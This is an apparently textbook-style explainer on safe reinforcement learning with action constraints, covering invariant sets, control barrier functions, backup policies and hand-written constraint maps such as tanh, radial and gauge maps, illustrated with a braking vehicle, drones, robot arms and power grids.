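The states with x + v²/4 ≤ 10 form an *invariant set*, meaning that a suitable choice of actions can keep the vehicle inside it forever. The corresponding property of a constraint is *recursive feasibility*: after any allowed action, the next state also has an allowed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) includes this property in its definition of safety, under which an action is safe only if some policy can satisfy the constraints at every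 later step. The rule "next position below 10" lacks this property because it accepts the state at 8.75 m and 4 m/s, which is outside the invariant set. No constraint can stop a vehicle that starts in such a state from passing 10 m.

For a general system, one can find an invariant set S that contains no dangerous states, then let A(s) be all actions that keep the next state in S. By induction, a system that starts in S stays safe. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, applied this method to a simulated electricity grid, where operators typically keep the frequency within a tenth of a hertz of its nominal value. Demand and renewable generation fluctuate, so an allowed action had to keep the next state in S for every disturbance up to a fixed size. They assumed a linear model and gave S flat faces, so that an optimisation program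 could find approximately the largest such set, together with a linear controller that keeps the state inside it.

The linear controller serves the same purpose as full braking in the vehicle example. Engineers use it only to prove that the set is invariant, so it can be crude. The neural policy can take any action in A(s) and can therefore perform better than the linear controller.

Computing the set of allowed actions is often the hard part. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) used invariant sets for two simulated drones. They acknowledge that deriving the allowed actions is not trivial in practice and that they chose test tasks where they could do it.

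### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(s) describes an invariant set by a single number, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual condition for systems that move in discrete steps:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

For h to qualify, every state with h(s) ≥ 0 must have at least one action that satisfies this condition. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows, by applying the condition repeatedly, that h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. Therefore h never becomes negative, which proves safety.

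For the vehicle, h = 10 − x − v²/4 is the distance to spare after an emergency stop, currently 0.75 m. The choice of γ determines how much of it the vehicle may use up in one step:

| γ | Distance to spare required after the step | Allowed accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | −2 to −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 m | −2 to −1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 m | −2 to −1.77 |

With γ = 1, the condition is the stopping-distance constraint. The policy may then use the whole 0.75 m at once, after which full braking is the only allowed action. A smaller γ makes the vehicle brake harder at first, but the interval of allowed accelerations always has some width. A constraint map needs that width because an invertible function can't map a line to a single point.

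*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the condition concerns only the immediate next state. The function h must therefore account for later states. The distance to the wall, 10 − x, is not a barrier function for this vehicle, because at 8.75 m and 4 m/s it is positive, but no action can keep it from becoming negative. Basic physics gives the right function for this vehicle, but nobody has a comparable formula for a drone in the middle of a flip.

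### Working backwards from the collision

*Reachability analysis* can compute the invariant set when there is no formula for it. The closed-loop tools described earlier followed a fixed policy forwards, whereas this calculation runs backwards from the collision states and considers all possible actions. The collision states form the initial unsafe set. The calculation adds every state in which all available actions lead into the unsafe set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states outside the unsafe set then form the largest possible invariant set.

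The usual implementation divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the vehicle's position and speed has 10,000 cells, which a computer can easily handle. A grid for a drone with ten state variables has 10²⁰ cells, which is too many to process.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid with a *backup policy*, a second controller whose only job is to bring the system to safety. The method starts with a small region around a resting point, within which a simple linear controller provably keeps the system. A state belongs to the invariant set if the backup policy, simulated from that state for a fixed time, reaches the region without breaking a limit. For the braking vehicle, the backup policy would be full braking and the region would be standing still before the wall, so the simulation would reproduce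 the stopping-distance constraint. Inside the set, A(s) is never empty because it contains the backup policy's action.

The backup policy can be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it for all states, because the controller simulates it at every decision. A state from which the policy fails isn't in the set, so a poorly trained backup policy makes the set smaller without making it unsafe. This avoids much of the difficulty described in the previous section, because the controller only has to simulate one trajectory at a time.

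Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop while staying below 3 m. The loop went above this ceiling, so perfect tracking would have broken the rule. Each method flew 10,000 episodes:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Hand-built barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
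| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

The methods in the last three rows are equally safe, so their differences in error come largely from how much freedom each one leaves the policy. The learned backup policy could recover from 69% of the test states near the ceiling, and the hand-designed one from 35.5%. On a simpler lane-keeping task with three state variables, where a grid is feasible, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible invariant set in the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined. The policy's last layer projects each action into the allowed set, and when they removed it after training, no episode was safe.

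### Choosing among certified controllers

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) build the invariant set into the list of actions. Every 0.1 seconds, their policy picks one of 81 feedback controllers to fly the drone, instead of commanding the rotors directly. All 81 share a single Lyapunov function, and each keeps the drone inside the same region of small tracking errors. The policy can therefore switch between them in any order, even at random early in training, without the drone leaving that region.

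The shared function matters because switching between controllers can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable by itself. Tsai and colleagues assembled a second library of 81 stable controllers with more widely spaced settings, for which the same calculation found no shared function. Policies using either library flew safely in normal conditions. When the sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, policies stayed safe in every run with the certified library and in 2% of runs with the other. The certificate assumes no delay, so this result is only empirical.

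The learned policy reduced the hovering error by only about 18% compared with always using the middle controller in the library. A fixed list of controllers gives the policy a much narrower choice than the continuous set A(s) of a constraint map.

### When the dynamics are unknown

These methods all depend on knowing how the machine responds to an action. Tabas and Zhang's method needs a linear model and a bound on everything the model leaves out. A barrier function needs a prediction of the next state, and Yun and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and free of randomness.

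Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s², less than the model assumes. It then needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s but has only 3 m, so it will hit the wall at 1.7 m/s or more, even if every action comes from A(s) = [−2, −0.92]. An engineer can prepare for this by assuming weaker braking and replacing the stopping distance v²/4 with v²/2, but the vehicle will then approach every wall more slowly, even on dry roads.

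The alternative is to learn the effect of an action from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, take a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a distance, and predict its next value with a simple formula:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)ᵀa

Here w(s) is the output of a small neural network, and each entry gives how strongly one component of the action changes c in the present state. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and ten hidden neurons were enough. Keeping the predicted c below its limit is a linear constraint on the action, so A(s) conveniently consists of the actions on one side of a hyperplane. Brahmanage and colleagues later reused the same formula to learn a constraint map for limits on states.

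Dalal and colleagues added a final layer that corrected forbidden actions and tested it on a ball controlled by its velocity and a spaceship controlled by its thrust, with two tasks for each. They saw no violations in any of the ten training runs per task, whereas using penalties in the reward instead left many. They also included a safety margin: the ball had to stay between 0 and 1, but the correction began at 0.1 and 0.9.

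The slack is important because the formula predicts no change when the action is zero. That is correct for the ball, which stops when its commanded velocity is zero, but wrong for anything that coasts. If c is the braking vehicle's position, the formula predicts that a vehicle coasting at 7 m stays at 7 m, but it actually reaches 8.5 m. Short time steps make this error smaller, and a margin can cover the rest.

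Adding a constant term would fix the coasting problem, but a linear approximation would still miss the curvature. For the vehicle, the exact change in x + v²/4 is 1.5 + 0.875a + 0.0625a². Dropping the quadratic term moves the edge of A(s) from −0.92 to −0.86. If the policy takes the action at the new edge, the vehicle can no longer stop before 10.05 m. The error is only 5 cm, but the vehicle has left the invariant set, and no later action can prevent the collision. The induction behind the guarantee needs the condition to hold at every step, so an approximation error of unknown size invalidates it.

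An engineer could restore the guarantee by tightening the limit by the largest possible prediction error, but fitting a network to data gives only an average error on that data. Dalal and colleagues found that a more accurate model could be worse for safety. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the predictions improved but the corrections became less effective. They also concede that their goal may be impossible to achieve in general, because some actions have consequences far in the future.

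*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a method that monitors the policy with a Gaussian process, a learned model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The policy acts freely while the model indicates that the system can very probably still return to a verified invariant set, and otherwise a backup policy takes over. The resulting guarantee permits a small probability of failure, and someone must still supply the backup policy and its invariant set.

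### Empty sets, tight sets and missing hazards

An empty A(s) is the easiest failure to detect, provided the software checks for it. At 8.75 m and 4 m/s, the rule "next position below 10" requires an acceleration below −6, but the brakes can only reach −2, so A(s) is empty. A program that computes only the upper end of the interval will return −6 and may continue without an error message. Even a correct invariant set doesn't rule out an empty A(s), because a sensor error or a disturbance larger than the model allows can put the vehicle outside the set. The controller then needs a fallback such as full braking, and the engineer should record each such event because the guarantee did not apply.

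A set can also be so tight that the task becomes impossible. If the vehicle has to reach a loading dock at 9.8 m but the constraint includes a safety margin of half a metre, it will stop at 9.5 m and stay there. It always has an allowed action and never breaks a rule. The signs are a low return with zero violations, and actions that stay at the edge of A(s) step after step. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filters based on barrier functions can make a system circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. The hand-built barrier function in the drone experiment was also too restrictive, because its condition worked through thrust alone and ignored the drone's ability to rotate. The position error was six times that of the best method.

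The worst error is to omit a hazard from the constraint, because the controller's records won't show it. A correct constraint map guarantees zero violations of the constraint as written, even if the policy causes harm that the constraint doesn't cover. For example, the stopping-distance constraint doesn't account for a car following close behind, so a policy that brakes late and hard satisfies it even if this risks a rear-end collision.

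Engineers can only find such gaps by measuring what the constraint leaves out. Tsai and colleagues state that their certificate covers tracking errors and no other physical limits, so they recorded the drone's altitude, tilt and sideways distance separately. When they delayed the sensor readings by 100 milliseconds, a delay their model did not include, they found from these measurements that none of the policies kept the drone safe.

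## Writing the constraint map by hand

Once an engineer knows which actions are allowed, the policy still needs a function that maps every latent action to one of them. If the set of allowed actions has a simple shape, the engineer can write that function by hand. Rietz and colleagues built the constrained normalising-flow policy (CNFP) this way and presented it in a seven-page paper at a robotics workshop in May 2024.

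Rietz and colleagues assume that each constraint allows a *convex* set of actions, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed actions contains only allowed actions. They call this a relatively strong assumption, and make it because invertible maps into convex sets are fairly easy to find. They developed maps for boxes, balls and ellipsoids. Each map replaces tanh in Soft Actor-Critic's density formula. In FlowPG, Brahmanage and colleagues instead train a network to learn the map. The CNFP paper shows its maps in drawings but gives no formulas for them, so the formulas below are standard ones from other work or follow from a short calculation.

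### Intervals and boxes

At 7 m and 3 m/s, the braking vehicle may choose any acceleration from −2 to −0.917 m/s². The midpoint of this interval is −1.4585 and its half-width is 0.5415, so the map is

a = −1.4585 + 0.5415 tanh(z)

This is the squashing function of Soft Actor-Critic, shifted and narrowed. A latent action of z = 1 gives a = −1.05. After that step the vehicle is at 8.37 m, moving at 2.48 m/s, and full braking would stop it at 9.90 m, about 10 cm before the wall.

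The slope of the map at z = 1 is 0.227. If z follows a standard Gaussian, its density there is 0.242, so the density of the action is 0.242/0.227 = 1.06. A density above 1 is possible because the interval is only 1.083 wide. Even a uniform distribution over it would have a density of 0.92.

The midpoint and half-width change with the state. Solving the stopping-distance constraint for a gives the upper limit in terms of the gap g and the speed v:

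a_max = √(1 + 16g − 4v) − 1 − 2v

If this exceeds 2, the motor's own limit of 2 applies instead. The formula holds for speeds of at least 1 m/s. At 3 m/s it gives the following maps:

| Gap (m) | Allowed accelerations (m/s²) | Action for z = 0 | Action for z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 5 | −2 to 1.31 | −0.35 | 0.91 |
| 4 | −2 to 0.28 | −0.86 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −2 to −0.92 | −1.46 | −1.05 |
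| 2.5 | −2 to −1.61 | −1.81 | −1.66 |

At a gap of 2.25 m only full braking remains, so the program has to output −2 directly instead of using the map.

Narrow intervals also reduce the entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic. If the network outputs the same distribution of z in two states, the action entropies differ by the logarithm of the ratio of the intervals' half-widths. Moving from the full interval to the one at 3 m lowers the entropy by ln(2/0.5415) = 1.31. The bonus therefore works like a small penalty on states with little freedom, and the vehicle may learn to keep a little further from the wall than the constraint requires.

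For several action components with separate limits, the allowed set is a box, and each component gets its own interval map:

aᵢ = mᵢ + hᵢ tanh(zᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the midpoint and hᵢ the half-width for component i. Since each component depends only on its own latent number, the determinant is the product of the slopes, hᵢ(1 − tanh² zᵢ). *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) points out that tanh squashing can't handle a limit on a weighted sum of the components.

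### Balls and ellipsoids

Suppose a drone may accelerate horizontally at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, so its allowed set is a disc. Squashing each component separately would turn the latent action (3, 4) into (1.99, 2.00), a total acceleration of 2.82 m/s², which is above the limit. The engineer could shrink the square of possible outputs until its corners fit inside the disc, but it would then cover only 64% of the allowed actions.

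A ball needs a map that squashes the length of the latent action and keeps its direction:

a = c + R z / √(1 + ‖z‖²)

Here c is the centre, R the radius and ‖z‖ the length of z. The fraction z/√(1 + ‖z‖²) always has length below 1, so the action stays inside the ball. The latent action (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (1.18, 1.57), which has length 1.96 m/s². This formula appears in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* by Liao, Yu and Yang (2026). They credit it to Kasaura and colleagues, whose version uses tanh.

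The determinant takes one more step. Write r for ‖z‖. Along the ray from the centre, the map stretches small distances by R/(1 + r²)^(3/2). In each of the d − 1 directions across the ray, it stretches them by R/(1 + r²)^(1/2). Multiplying these factors gives

|det J| = Rᵈ (1 + r²)^(−(d+2)/2)

For the drone, with d = 2 and a standard Gaussian z, the density is 0.040 at zero acceleration and reaches its highest value, 0.142, at 1.73 m/s². An untrained policy therefore tends towards strong accelerations, as it did with tanh in one dimension.

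An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball. If a car's tyres allow 8 m/s² of braking or 6 m/s² of cornering, but not both at once, the allowed set is roughly an ellipse. The engineer replaces Rz in the formula with Qz, where Q is an invertible matrix, here with 8 and 6 on its diagonal. In the determinant, |det Q| replaces Rᵈ.

Kasaura and colleagues extend the idea to other convex sets with a map called *radial squashing*. A ray from the centre through the proposed action leaves the allowed set at an exit point. If the proposal is t times as far from the centre as the exit point, the map places the output tanh(t) times as far from the centre as the exit point. A proposal exactly on the boundary has t = 1, so it moves back to 76% of its original distance from the centre.

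### Why the network's weights don't matter

The safety proof for the braking map takes three lines. The network outputs a real number z, whatever its weights. Tanh(z) therefore lies strictly between −1 and 1. So a lies strictly between −1.4585 − 0.5415 = −2 and −1.4585 + 0.5415 = −0.917.

The argument does not depend on the network's size, so it holds for 67,000 weights or 67 million. Unlike a verifier's proof, it also covers every random action the policy might draw at every step of training.

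The proof depends on how the limits are rounded. The exact upper limit is √37 − 7 ≈ −0.91724, so the rounded value −0.917 is slightly too permissive. If z is above about 4.2, the vehicle can overshoot its last safe stopping point by up to a fifth of a millimetre, which is enough to leave the invariant set. An engineer should therefore always round limits inwards, here to −0.918. The program also has to handle a network output that isn't a number, which can happen when training diverges.

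### The navigation experiment

Rietz and colleagues tested the CNFP on the navigation task in which a large penalty had made one agent too cautious. The agent is a point on a walled rectangular map, and a rectangular obstacle in the middle blocks the direct path to the target. The policy receives the point's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and the battery level. Each action moves the point by at most 1 unit along each axis. The reward is minus the distance to the target, plus a bonus of 10 for reaching it. A new target then appears at random.

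Each step uses 1% of the battery, and the map has a charging station on each side. Episodes last 100 steps. A battery that starts full reaches the 20% limit after 80 steps, so an agent that never charged would break the limit only in the last 20 steps.

The CNFP combines two maps. The obstacle map is a box, which shrinks near an obstacle to exclude every move that would cause a collision. The battery map is a circle, which is large and centred at zero displacement while the charge is high. As the battery drains, the circle shrinks and its centre moves to the nearest charging station. The policy applies the obstacle map last, which gives obstacles priority.

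Three Soft Actor-Critic agents served as baselines: one without constraints, the one with the penalty, and one with Lagrange multipliers.

| Agent | Task performance | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| CNFP | optimal within a few episodes | almost none throughout |
| Unconstrained | optimal, about as fast | many throughout |
| Penalty of 100 | never reached a good level | many at first, few later |
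| Lagrange multipliers | close to optimal only at the end | many at first, few later |

These descriptions summarise learning curves averaged over three random seeds. The CNFP had the easiest learning problem, since it could maximise the original reward and ignore the constraints. The Lagrangian agent had the same reward but also had to weigh violations, which slowed it down.

Rietz and colleagues call the CNFP's constraint satisfaction "quasi-perfect" when discussing the curves and "perfect" when summarising the results. They don't explain the remaining violations, which matter because correct maps should give exactly zero. One possible cause is the order of the maps, because the obstacle map can push an action back out of the battery map's circle.

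### How much of the behaviour is programmed

The comparison is uneven because only the CNFP started with information about where the obstacles were. Its designers calculated the box from the map, whereas the baselines had to learn the layout by colliding with obstacles. A fourth baseline that projected its actions into the same sets would have shown how much of the advantage came from the flow and how much from the extra information.

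The task also suits the method unusually well, because the point has no inertia and checking one step ahead is enough to prevent collisions.

Even in this simple world, requiring the allowed set to be convex can rule out collision-free moves. Suppose the corner of the obstacle lies 0.2 units to the right of the point and 0.2 units above it. The collision-free moves then form an L shape, which is not convex. Two boxes tie for the largest that fits inside the L and includes standing still, and each covers 71% of the L. One lets the point pass the corner on the left and the other lets it pass underneath, so whoever writes the map also chooses the route. Radial squashing could cover the whole L, because it only requires that the straight line from the centre to each allowed action stays inside the set.

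The battery map guides the agent even more. Taken literally, the constraint forbids an action only if that step would take the battery below 20%, and by then the nearest charger may be out of reach. Rietz and colleagues therefore move the circle towards a charger well before the limit. This forbids many moves that the written constraint permits. They have also programmed the trip to the charger themselves, so their policy network doesn't have to learn to charge when the battery is low.

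Writing the constraint map by hand is sensible engineering. The results show that a designer who already knows a safe behaviour can build it into the policy without slowing down the rest of its learning. But because the designer supplies the safe behaviour, the results don't show that the method can find it.

The braking map also builds in a default behaviour, shown in the z = 0 column of the earlier table. If the network always output 0, the vehicle would coast at a gap of 10 m and brake harder as it approached the wall. The designer can choose this default by choosing the centre of the map. Liao and colleagues limit how fast each joint's command may change and centre their map on the previous command, so z = 0 leaves the command unchanged.

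### What an inspector can see

Rietz and colleagues also argue that the CNFP is interpretable. An inspector can plot how each map changes the distribution of actions, explain how a particular unsafe action becomes a safe one, and notice when a map is too permissive.

In the braking-vehicle example, the formula for a_max holds only from 1 m/s upwards, which an engineer could easily forget. At 0.3 m/s and 2.25 cm from the wall, the vehicle needs full braking to stop in time, but the formula gives an upper limit of −1.2. At −1.2 the vehicle needs 3.75 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.19 m/s. The formula fails here because it assumes that the deceleration continues after the vehicle has stopped. Under that assumption, the vehicle rolls back to where it started by the end of the half-second, and the stopping-distance check covers only that final position.

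The claim of interpretability is well supported here, because an inspector can find this error with a calculator, or by plotting the limit against gap and speed and looking at the low-speed corner. In a trained network, the equivalent mistake would be spread over thousands of weights.

The map does not explain the policy's choices within the allowed set. At 7 m and 3 m/s, it explains why the vehicle brakes at 0.917 m/s² or more, but not why the vehicle brakes at 1.05 rather than 1.9. That choice comes from the network, which Rietz and colleagues acknowledge remains a black box. The difference in braking can matter to a passenger or to the driver behind.

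The map makes the network's own output slightly harder to read, because anyone studying the network also has to run the map to know what that output means. For example, a latent action of 1 means strong acceleration at a gap of 10 m but strong braking at 2.5 m. The experiment measured returns and violations, so it doesn't show whether people understand a CNFP better than an ordinary policy.

### Maps on robots and power grids

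Rietz and colleagues named non-convex maps and learnable maps as the next steps, but the same four authors do not seem to have published a follow-up. Other researchers have built similar maps, and some of the best evidence for the approach predates the CNFP.

The case most similar to the braking example is a robot arm. In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2020) calculate the range of safe accelerations for each joint and map the network's output, a number from −1 to 1, linearly onto that range. The limits cover position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The jerk limit complicates the calculation because it prevents the joint from switching to full braking instantly. The procedure works out the hardest braking that the limits permit, adjusts it to the times when the network can make decisions,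 and solves for the highest acceleration that still lets the joint stop at its position limit. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds per joint.

They trained a simulated arm with seven joints to move as fast as possible, a task that rewards working right at the limits. They then generated 1,000 trajectories with each trained policy, making 240 decisions a second:

| Method | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed, as a share of the limit |
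|---|---|---|
| Map onto safe accelerations | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| Gradual penalty near the limits | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| No reward after a violation | 52.7% | 0.71 |

The best possible average speed was 0.92, so the map barely slowed the arm. Both penalties made the arm slower and did not prevent violations. Kiemel and Kröger also trained a policy in simulation to balance a ball on a plate, and transferred it to a real arm.

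Their map treats each joint separately, which works because these limits don't involve the other joints. Collisions and torque limits depend on several joints at once, so the follow-up, *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021), keeps the linear map for the individual joint limits and also computes braking accelerations.

Rietz and colleagues suspected that invertible maps also exist for more complex polytopes (shapes with flat faces). Tabas and Zhang had already published one in 2021 for controlling the frequency of a power grid. Suppose two batteries can each absorb up to 1 MW, and together may supply no more than 1 MW. The network ends in a tanh, so it outputs a point in the square from −1 to 1, such as (0.8, 0.4). The larger component is 0.8, so the point lies 80% of the way from the centre to the edge of the square. Used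 directly as power outputs, these values would supply 1.2 MW, or 120% of the limit. The map multiplies the point by 0.8/1.2 to give (0.53, 0.27), which supplies 0.8 MW and lies 80% of the way to the edge of the allowed set.

The same rule works for any number of flat faces. The program calculates how much of each limit the point would use and rescales the point using the largest share, without solving an optimisation problem. Tabas and Zhang centre the map on the output of their safe linear controller, which becomes the default action. They prove that the policy is safe for every choice of network weights, as long as the grid starts inside the invariant set. In a simulated grid, the policy ran at lower cost than safe linear controllers. They used a training algorithm that doesn't need densities, but a flow policy could use the map too. The map's determinant is the scaling factor raised to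 the power of the number of components, which is (0.8/1.2)² = 0.44 here.

Choosing the wrong shape can make a policy perform much worse, even if it stays safe. Liao and colleagues compared a ball with a box on simulated humanoid robots whose joints have different speed limits. The allowed set is a box, so a safe ball can't be wider than the box's narrowest side. On the Unitree H1, which has ten controlled joints, no policy broke the limits with either shape, but the robot fell in every episode with the ball and in 49% of episodes with the box. Even if all the box's sides were equal, the largest ball that fits inside would fill only 0.25% of it in ten dimensions.

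*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a table-tennis robot arm that has beaten professional-level players in official matches. Every 32 milliseconds, its policy chooses a target position and velocity for each of eight joints. The position-velocity pairs that a joint can reach in that time form a small convex polygon. A radial map, similar to that of Kasaura and colleagues, places the policy's output inside the polygon, and a conventional planner then computes the motion. The map takes about 23 microseconds per joint.

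An invertible radial map can still distort badly. In one illustration by Richter and colleagues, the target set is about 60 times longer than it is wide. A simple map crowds most points into the narrow regions, so the policy would need far more samples to explore the rest. They reduce the crowding by first stretching the directions to match an ellipsoid that approximates the target set.

They also compared their map with Kiemel and Kröger's published code, which lets the policy choose only one of position, velocity or acceleration for each joint. In simulation, the two-dimensional map returned more balls and produced faster shots with more topspin. It also beat a controller that could request any position and velocity, reachable or not, and left the planner to get as close as possible. Aim and backspin did not differ significantly.

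Richter and colleagues note that their map guarantees only that the present plan is feasible. To keep later plans feasible, they require every plan to end in an invariant set, which they compute in advance.

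## Satisfying several constraints at once

So far the braking vehicle has had only one constraint, which is to avoid the wall ahead. If a car follows close behind, the engineer may also want to limit how hard the vehicle brakes. Rietz and colleagues handle such cases by chaining maps, one for each constraint, with the map for the most important constraint applied last. Each map adds one term to the density formula, so adding a constraint is easy. They state that the final distribution "only has support over" the intersection of the allowed sets, meaning that every action satisfies all the constraints, but this is not true in general.

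### Only the last constraint is guaranteed

Suppose a narrow constraint allows actions from 0.5 to 0.9 and a wide one allows actions from −1 to 1, so their intersection is the narrow interval. The narrow map first turns the latent action z into x = 0.7 + 0.2 tanh(z), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The wide map then outputs a = tanh(x). Since tanh(0.5) = 0.462 and tanh(0.9) = 0.716, the final actions fill the interval from 0.462 to 0.716.

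Actions below 0.5 break the narrow constraint. If z follows a standard Gaussian, this happens 16% of the time. The policy also can't produce any action above 0.716, which rules out 46% of the allowed interval. The wide map causes both problems, even though x already satisfied the wide constraint.

A two-map chain outputs the actions in f₂(A₁), the image of the first allowed set under the second map. This image lies in A₂, because f₂ only outputs actions in A₂, but it can lie partly or wholly outside A₁. Violating the first constraint in this way causes no error during training, because the density formula is correct whether or not the actions are allowed.

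The same thing happens to the vehicle. At 7 m and 3 m/s, the wall constraint allows accelerations from −2 to −0.918 m/s² (rounded inwards). Suppose the car behind can cope with braking of up to 1.5 m/s², so the rear constraint allows accelerations from −1.5 to 2 m/s². If the wall map comes last, the chain can output anything from −1.95 to −0.94 m/s². With a standard Gaussian z, the vehicle brakes harder than the rear constraint allows 43% of the time, although any acceleration between −1.5 and −0.918 m/s² would satisfy both constraints.

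### When chaining does work

Chaining is safe if each map changes only its own component of the action, for example if one limits steering and the other acceleration. It also works if the last map leaves the earlier set unchanged. In the interval example, the engineer could replace tanh with a function that returns x unchanged when x is between −0.9 and 0.9, and squeezes values outside that range into the gaps between ±0.9 and ±1. The final actions then fill the narrow interval exactly.

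Applying the narrow map last is also safe, because the narrow interval lies inside the wide one. But the narrow map then receives only inputs between −1 and 1, so the final actions range from 0.548 to 0.852 and do not cover about a quarter of the allowed interval.

A less obvious case is when the last map only pulls actions towards a fixed point. Because the allowed sets are convex, pulling an action towards a point that satisfies every constraint can't break any of them. The plain tanh fails because it pulls towards 0, which the narrow constraint forbids. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a suitable map, which moves every point along a straight line towards a chosen anchor. If the anchor satisfies all the constraints, so does the output of a chain that uses these maps after its first map, though the chain may not reach every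 allowed action.

### When the constraints conflict

At a gap of 2.5 m and a speed of 3 m/s, the wall constraint requires braking of at least 1.615 m/s², but the rear constraint still allows only 1.5 m/s², so no action satisfies both. If the wall map is applied last, the vehicle brakes hard and risks being hit from behind. If the rear map is applied last, the vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² at most and reaches the wall at 1.2 m/s or more.

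Rietz and colleagues consider it desirable that the chain still satisfies the highest-priority constraint. For example, their navigation agent still avoids the obstacle when its battery is low. Ranking constraints this way is right when one kind of harm is clearly worse and the machine has to act anyway, such as a moving vehicle that must choose an acceleration.

An empty intersection can also mean that a sensor is faulty or a setting is wrong. A robot arm whose limits suddenly contradict each other should stop and wait for an operator, if it can stand still safely. Following the higher-ranked limit would hide the fault. The chain can't distinguish a fault from a real conflict, because it outputs an action in either case. It can also violate the lower-ranked constraint when there is no conflict, as it did with the vehicle at 7 m.

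The controller therefore needs a separate test for conflicts. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (Tabas and Zhang, 2022) uses a small linear program that loosens every limit by the same amount s and finds the smallest s for which some action satisfies them all. If s is negative, some action satisfies every limit with a margin. If s is zero, the allowed set has no interior, and if it is positive, the set is empty. For the vehicle, s is −0.29 at a gap of 3 m and about +0.06 at 2.5 m. The controller can use the constraint map while s is negative and otherwise switch to its fallback.

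Passing this test at one step doesn't guarantee passing it at the next. At 3 m/s with a gap of 3 m, an acceleration of −1 m/s² satisfies both constraints. Half a second later the vehicle is 1.625 m from the wall at 2.5 m/s and must brake at 1.88 m/s² or harder, which the rear limit forbids. The constraints are recursively feasible separately but not together, so the engineer has to combine them before computing the invariant set. With braking limited to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/3 instead of v²/4. At 3 m/s this is exactly 3 m, so −1.5 m/s² is the only acceleration that avoids a later conflict.

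### One map into the intersection

A single map whose range is the intersection of the constraint sets avoids the problems of chaining. When the action has one component, the engineer can use the ordinary interval map between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

If each component's constraints form a convex set, the intersection of those sets is also convex. If the sets are polytopes, the engineer can combine all their limits into one list, which defines a single polytope. Tabas and Zhang use the *gauge map*, which divided the power between two batteries in the previous section, to map a square, or a cube in higher dimensions, onto this polytope.

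Write each limit as Fᵢ·a ≤ gᵢ and choose a centre c that satisfies all of them with room to spare. The slack of limit i is bᵢ = gᵢ − Fᵢ·c, which is positive. A move from c by t times a vector v uses up t Fᵢ·v of that slack, so it reaches limit i at t = bᵢ/(Fᵢ·v) if Fᵢ·v is positive. The ray leaves the polytope at the smallest such t. The reciprocal of this smallest t is the *gauge* of v:

γ(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢ·v / bᵢ)

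The gauge is the largest share of any slack that a move by v would use. Now let the network's squashed output v lie in the square from −1 to 1, and write ‖v‖∞ for the size of its largest component, which is the share of the way to the square's edge. The map keeps this share the same:

a = c + (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) v

Since the gauge grows in proportion to the vector, the rescaled move has a gauge of ‖v‖∞, which is at most 1, so the action satisfies every limit at once. The map is also invertible, because multiplying w = a − c by γ(w)/‖w‖∞ recovers v from an allowed action a. For v = 0, the action is c.

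As an example, take a drone approaching a wall. It chooses an acceleration a₁ towards the wall and a₂ sideways, each between −2 and 2 m/s². It must slow down by at least 0.5 m/s², and a neighbouring drone rules out actions with a₂ − a₁ above 3. Take c = (−1, 0) and a squashed output of v = (−0.4, 0.8):

| Limit | Slack at c | Slack used by v | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≥ −2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
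| a₁ ≤ −0.5 | 0.5 | none | – |
| a₂ ≤ 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| a₂ ≥ −2 | 2 | none | – |
| a₂ − a₁ ≤ 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The largest share is 0.6, and the largest component of v is 0.8. The map therefore multiplies v by 0.8/0.6 and gives the action (−1.53, 1.07). For this action, a₂ − a₁ = 2.6, which uses 80% of the slack in the neighbour's limit. Another constraint would add a row to the table, and the order of the rows doesn't matter.

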